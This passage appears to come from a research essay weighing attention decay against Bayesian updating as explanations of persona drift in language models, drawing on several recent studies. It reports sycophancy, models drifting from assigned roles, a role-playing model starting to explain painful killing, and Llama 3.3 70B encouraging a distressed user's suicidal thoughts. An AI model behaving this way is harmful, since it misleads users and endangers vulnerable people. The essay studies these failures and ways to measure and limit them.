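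Intervening only after detecting drift had no clear overall advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule (p = 0.769). Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder (p = 0.008). The specific instructions worked best by far, but the monitor had the scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success. This may have led the models to display those symptoms rather than play the student more faithfully.

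The benefits faded quickly. The researchers removed each reminder from the conversation after one reply. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points from one rating to the next when the full persona had appeared in between, and fell by 5.19 when it had not. The steep decline at the start, before any reminders, inflates the second figure. Giving five reminders instead of three made little difference to the final scores.

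The falling scores may also overstate how much of the persona was lost. A student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four turns. This could explain part of the decline seen without reminders, but not the differences between conditions.

### Why recovery is ambiguous

These results fit the attention-decay account, but they don't establish it. A reminder puts text about the persona next to the reply, where the model may attend to it more easily, but it also provides new evidence that the persona is still wanted. Even an exact Bayesian who remembered the original prompt perfectly could learn from that evidence. Leins and colleagues did not measure attention, so they can't separate these effects.

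The short reminder doesn't describe the student, so if it restored symptoms of ADHD, the model must have recovered them from the original prompt or its own earlier replies. At least some of the persona was therefore still available, even though the model had stopped expressing it.

A remedy can also improve behaviour without undoing whatever caused the drift. In *ContextEcho*, a remedy called A-anchor strengthened the usual assistant style in all 23 models. Models that had drifted little scored near the maximum with it, which suggests that it resets style in general rather than correcting drift specifically.

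A persona's recovery after a reminder doesn't establish why it drifted. Suppose a system prompt initially adds 2 to the base-10 log-odds of a persona, and the total falls to 0.5 over a long conversation. The model may have lost most of the prompt's evidence, so that the prompt now contributes only 0.5 and the conversation contributes nothing. Or the prompt may still contribute 2 and the conversation −1.5. In both cases, a reminder worth another 2 would raise the total to 2.5.

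Increasing attention to the original prompt avoids adding new text, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the boost doubled whatever the prompt still contributed, the total would rise from 0.5 to 1 in the first case and from 0.5 to 2.5 in the second. So the model would return towards its persona even if it had never lost any of the original evidence.

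## Persona drift as updating, and tests that separate the explanations

A model can have good reason to drift from its persona even if it still attends fully to its system prompt. If a user asks a model playing a vampire for 20 recipes, the conversation looks more and more like ordinary assistance, so a vampire becomes a less likely source of the next reply. On this updating account, the model treats a long conversation as evidence about what kind of exchange it is and who is taking part, and its behaviour changes accordingly. The attention-decay account instead attributes the drift to the model attending less to the system prompt.

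### What each account predicts

An example with invented numbers shows where the accounts differ. Suppose post-training favours the default assistant over a persona by 100 to 1, and a system prompt assigning the persona multiplies its odds by 10,000. The persona then starts ahead by 100 to 1. Over the next 20 turns, remarks in character multiply its odds by 1,000 in total, remarks typical of ordinary assistance divide them by 1,000, and neutral remarks leave them unchanged.

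An exact updater multiplies all of these factors together. A model with pure decay multiplies the system prompt's log-odds by a discount factor of 0.9 each turn, regardless of what the conversation contains, which leaves 12% of them after 20 turns. The default assistant's advantage doesn't shrink, because it comes from the model's weights rather than the text.

| Conversation | Probability of the persona, updating | Probability of the persona, decay |
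|---|---|---|
| 20 neutral turns | 99% | 3% |
| 20 turns of ordinary assistance | 9% | 3% |
| 20 turns in character | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 20 neutral turns, with the persona prompt moved to the end | 99% | 99% |
| No persona prompt, 20 turns in character | 91% | 1% |

Neutral filler should cause drift if the persona prompt's influence decays, but not if the model is updating on what the conversation contains. Under updating, the direction of drift should follow the content. Moving the persona prompt should matter only under decay. A model without a persona prompt provides another test, because it has no early instruction to lose. Decay would leave it at its default, so any drift away from the default needs another cause.

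Real models could do both, and two of these predictions need qualifying. Text that is neutral between a vampire and an assistant may still be evidence that the conversation is strange. Exact updating can also depend on position if it allows for role changes, as in the switching-speaker model, so a position effect is evidence only against updating with a fixed role.

### Drift without a system prompt

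In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift in models with no system prompt. They first recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They then subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

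Three other models then simulated users in coding, writing, therapy-like and philosophical conversations, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis in coding and writing conversations, but drifted much further from it when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. This pattern held for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

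A fading system prompt can't explain this drift, since there was no system prompt. Length is also a poor explanation for the difference between topics, because they all had the same turn limit. The results fit the updating account better, but they don't show that the models had changed their estimate of who was speaking. In some of the messages that caused drift, users asked for a particular voice, such as writing that felt "rougher, more ironic", and a model could answer in that voice just because it was requested.

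Lu and colleagues also tried to predict each reply's position from the preceding user message. Across 15,000 messages, the latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before. That would be an extreme recency effect and would count against the idea that the model accumulates evidence gradually.

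A simpler explanation is the conversation's topic. Messages in a therapy conversation tend to resemble each other, so any one of them indicates the topic, and the topic accounts for much of the variation in position. Comparing consecutive replies from the same conversation mostly removes the effect of topic, leaving little variation for the message to predict. Putting the same message after different conversations would better test how much the earlier turns matter.

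### Real sessions compared with filler

*ContextEcho* comes closest to the filler test. Its main experiment used a real session of 9,643 steps in which Claude helped someone with a programming project. The researchers cut the session at 12 points and asked each model a few personal questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" As a control, they replaced the session with Lorem ipsum text with the same number of characters and pattern of turns, so its length in tokens matched only approximately.

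A judge model scored the answers from 0 (a personal opinion stated without reservation) to 3 (the usual disclaimer that an AI has no preferences). The table shows average scores for six of the 23 models.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 1.78 | 0.43 |
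| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after filler. Pure decay predicts no difference, because both texts push earlier material equally far back. The direction of the difference also fits the updating account, because Claude's replies in the session had a personal, first-person style and most of the models then answered in a more personal style.

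However, the filler had its own effect. In a larger experiment with 57 donated sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.20 lower after a real session than after filler, but 0.68 lower than with no earlier conversation. If these figures are comparable, filler alone lowered the score by about 0.48, or roughly 70% of the total drop. Exact updating on neutral text would leave the score unchanged. A defender of the updating account could object that pages of fake Latin are not neutral, since few helpful assistants ever receive them. Ordinary text on an unrelated subject would be a better control.

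The difference for Opus 4.1 is close to zero, but it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already answering in a personal style. The small difference therefore doesn't mean that it kept the usual assistant style.

The timing of drift is harder to reconcile with decay, because a model has little to forget after one message but can infer within a few what kind of exchange it is in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 lower than its filler control after a single step of the real session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no gap after five steps but a gap of 0.68 after 25. Over the 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly.

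Shuffling a real session, or replacing it with an unrelated one, changed the score by less than 0.02, so the drift evidently didn't depend on the session's particular history. An exchangeable updater would produce the same result if every part of a coding session were similar evidence about the kind of exchange. But as with the one-sided lists of persona examples, we can't tell from this result how much weight each position has.

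The measured size of these effects depends on the judge model. Across five judges, estimates of the average gap for Sonnet 5 ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, differing even in sign. With all five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5. Among newer models, the gap measured with the original judge was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

*ContextEcho* found that coding caused drift and *The Assistant Axis* found that it caused little, but they measured different things. *The Assistant Axis* recorded the model's internal activity while it was helping with the code, and *ContextEcho* tested how it answered questions about itself afterwards. A model could remain a conventional assistant during the task and still answer personal questions differently.

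### Separating length, personal content and identity

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy by varying the text before a user's message in 13 ways. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that calls for correction. Fourteen models answered 3,298 test messages, each from an invented user with a known profile. The table shows how much several kinds of earlier text changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

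| Text before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| 32,000 tokens including personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then the user's personal conversation | +3.53 |

The technical text slightly reduced agreement, so length alone did not make the models more agreeable. Whether agreement rose or fell depended on the content, as the updating account predicts. Short profiles had little effect when they described someone else. Identity mattered less for long conversations, which increased agreement even when they came from another person. The models may have been responding to a general sign that the exchange was personal, as well as to who the user was.

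The experiment also measures the effect of distance. Adding the profile to the technical text raised agreement by 3.87 points, from −1.45 to +2.42, compared with 6.97 points when the profile came directly before the message. In log-odds, calculated from an average starting rate of about 22%, the profile's effect still fell by about 40%. The technical text hardly repeats the profile's information about the user, so this is good evidence that distance weakened the profile's effect. It is also possible, though less likely, that the models took technical questions as a sign that the user wanted to be corrected.

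When the user's own conversation followed the profile, the profile added only 1.82 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that distance may have weakened the profile's effect, or that the conversation made the profile redundant. Both probably happened. The profile's effect fell by 3.10 points when the intervening text was technical, and by another 2.05 when the text was about the same user. A model that updates well would show this additional loss, because a profile adds less information once the user has already revealed most of it.

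### Moving a reminder

*ContextEcho* also varied the position of a reminder that told models they were AI assistants without aesthetic preferences, placing it either in the system prompt or in the conversation just before the question.

| Model | No reminder | In the system prompt | Just before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.83 | 2.57 | 3.00 |
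| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.93 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.40 | 2.73 | 2.88 |

The later position worked better for all four models, but the system prompt still provided 80 to 90% of the improvement, despite the long coding session after it. Strong decay would have removed much more of that improvement. The comparison isn't exact, because the version near the question also included a short formatting example, and scores near the maximum of 3 can hide a difference in strength.

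The effect of restating the session's original goal faded over the next 100 messages, while the reminder about being an AI stayed effective. On tests of strict output formats, models passed 82% of the time without a reminder, 95% immediately after one and 85% after 100 more messages. An unrelated exchange about converting units improved formatting just as much, and its effect faded in the same way. Early text can therefore lose some kinds of influence and keep others, so a single discount factor for the whole system prompt would not describe the pattern.

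### Arguments and books

Content can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to do and then asked again. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

| Model | Ten rounds of debate | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|
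| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The 54.7% figure for GPT-5 comes from debates in which another model argued the opposite side, so it isn't an estimate of how much ten rounds of ordinary conversation would change GPT-5's views. The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. The reading and research tasks covered political questions, so the columns differ in subject as well as activity.

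The reading results are more useful for separating the accounts, because the texts had a clear political direction. The models read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive writers, and Grok 4 changed its position 27.2% of the time. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that models moved towards the politics of the texts they read, whether conservative or progressive. Forgetting would make a model's answers depend less on earlier material, but it wouldn't explain why they follow the politics of the latest book.

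This is still only indirect evidence about speaker inference. A persuasive argument is evidence about the question itself, so it could change a model's answers without changing the model's estimate of who it is supposed to be. The model might also infer that a conversation full of conservative philosophy has a conservative assistant. To distinguish these explanations, one could give the model the same arguments labelled as examples of bad reasoning. The labels would make a conservative assistant less likely.

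Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. Under one-sided persuasion, the models' stated opinions changed early, while their behaviour kept changing over ten rounds. This is another case in which direct questions could miss later drift.

### Return to the default persona

The best evidence for decay comes from models that gradually lose an assigned character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000, and continued each conversation for over 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan, in others.

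The models became less faithful to their characters in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Their personality scores and wording moved towards those of the same models without an assigned character, rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the models with characters from those without. None of the conversations filled a model's context window, so the models hadn't run out of room for the system prompt.

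Updating explains the difference between the conversations well, because recipes and travel plans are evidence of an ordinary assistant, while interview questions addressed to Lestat are evidence of Lestat. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that the difference remained when they controlled for the number of tokens.

But updating does not easily explain the interview results. The questions addressed the character by name, and the model's earlier answers were largely in character, so the evidence for the character should have grown. Bigelow and colleagues found that examples of a persona strengthened it. Yet fidelity fell in the interviews, as decay predicts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the character description. Some questions were generic ones about jobs and hobbies, which may have led the model to give more ordinary answers as a vampire, but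 that seems unlikely to outweigh 100 rounds of role-play.

The accounts also have to explain why drift sometimes levels off, as it did in Dongre and colleagues' customer role-plays. They also told models to write exactly three formal bullet points and had the user make conflicting requests, such as asking for a more conversational style. Drift then fluctuated around a stable level over eight turns.

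Drift that levels off fits both decay and updating. If a system prompt's influence decays with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, it falls by 65% in the first ten turns and is almost gone after 40. Under updating, the probability of a persona also changes very little once it is close to zero or one. The behaviour the model settles into is more informative, because decay should bring the model to the behaviour it would have without the system prompt, whereas under updating the final behaviour depends on the conversation. The return to the default character during interviews fits decay, and the different results for different topics in *The Assistant Axis* fit updating.

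### Other causes of drift

Models may also drift because they have learned in training to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in three sets of human ratings, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

They found a clearer effect when a model acted as the judge in training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the values were emphasised and 36.9% when they were suppressed. They had selected 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is.

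A fixed tendency to agree can change a model's behaviour during a conversation only if something else changes too, such as the growing record of what the user believes. A model that correctly infers the user's views and then repeats them is both updating its beliefs about the user and applying a habit from training. Agreement explains the results in *ContextEcho* less well, because Claude's style in the transcript influenced answers to questions on which the user hadn't necessarily expressed a view.

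Long contexts can also make a model worse at tasks in general. *Persistent Personas?* found that in conversations about ordinary tasks, the quality of general answers eventually fell whether or not the model had an assigned character. During the interviews, however, models with a character became better at following general instructions as the character faded. In *ContextEcho*, 21 of 22 models did equally well on factual questions after filler and after the real session. The questions were very easy, such as 7 times 8, so this result rules out only a severe loss of ability.

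The model's own replies are harder to separate from updating, because they become part of the conversation. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of replying in character, and that this chance rises to two thirds if it does and falls to one third if it doesn't. The model will then settle into the character in some conversations and abandon it in others, but the average chance after the first reply is still 50%, as the martingale property requires. If the model is an exact Bayesian, its own replies can amplify an accidental lapse, but they can't make conversations drift in a predictable direction on average.

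In *ContextEcho*, all the models read a transcript they had not just written, so drift did not require lapses of their own. Actual conversations between models also seem to move in predictable directions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had copies of the same model debate for 20 turns. The debates began with similar replies, but each model moved towards its own characteristic style, and repeated runs ended similarly. When different models debated, they also moved towards each other's styles, though not equally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

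Some change is expected during a debate, so these results don't prove a violation of the martingale property. A more direct test would keep the user's messages the same and replace the assistant's earlier replies with typical default ones. If the drift disappeared, the model must have been following its earlier replies. If it remained, the user's messages or the length of the conversation would be the more likely cause. Giving the model the original replies labelled as another assistant's would show whether it uses them to infer its own character or just imitates nearby text.

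### Whether the updating is warranted

Even if drift is updating, the model may be inferring how the transcript will continue when it should be inferring which role the developer assigned. For example, suppose a tutor's system prompt tells it to ask questions instead of giving solutions. A student demands the answer 30 times, and the tutor gives in five times. Someone predicting the rest of the transcript should expect it to give in again. But the student would probably have made the same demands whichever teaching method the developer had chosen, so the demands are almost no evidence about the assigned role (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The tutor's lapses are evidence that it has failed to keep to its role, not that the developer has changed the role.

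The same conversation can therefore lower an exact updater's probability that the next reply will be in character while leaving its probability that the reply *should* be in character near 100%. A model that only continues the text will follow the first probability. A user's messages should still affect what the tutor says, by revealing that the student is tired or has misunderstood a term, but they shouldn't change who the tutor is.

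This argument assumes that the system prompt fixes the role. If a developer allows users to end a role-play, a request to stop is decisive evidence that the role has ended. The assigned role may also conflict with a more important requirement. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, how to kill someone painfully, it began to answer in character at the start of the conversation. After 102 rounds it had lost the persona and refused, which made it less faithful to the role but safer.

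Even without a system prompt, a model has a default character that its developer chose through post-training. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that character while talking to a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The user's distress was good evidence that the model should respond with more care, but it was no reason to stop being a responsible assistant.

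Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by raising the model's internal activity along the Assistant Axis to a set minimum whenever it fell below that level in certain layers. This reduced harmful replies by almost 60% on prompts that assigned dangerous personas, with little effect on tests of ability. It also prevented the harmful behaviour in the conversation with the distressed user. The method limits how far the model can move from the default, whether the movement comes from updating or something else, but it doesn't restore forgotten text.

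*ContextEcho* gives a reason not to treat the axis as a complete measure of persona. After a coding session, pushing Qwen3-32B towards the assistant end of the axis restored its internal position but did not make its answers more like the usual assistant's. That experiment intervened at only one layer, while Lu and colleagues limited activity in several at once, so the results don't directly conflict.

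Whether new text should change a model's opinions depends on what the text adds. A fact the model didn't know can justify a change of view. A long book by one side of a familiar political debate may contain little that the model didn't see in training, and its length is not evidence that it is right. AIhub leaves open which beliefs should change with experience and which should stay fixed. Sycophancy is a clearer case, because a user's profile can be excellent evidence of what they believe without being evidence that a particular claim is true.
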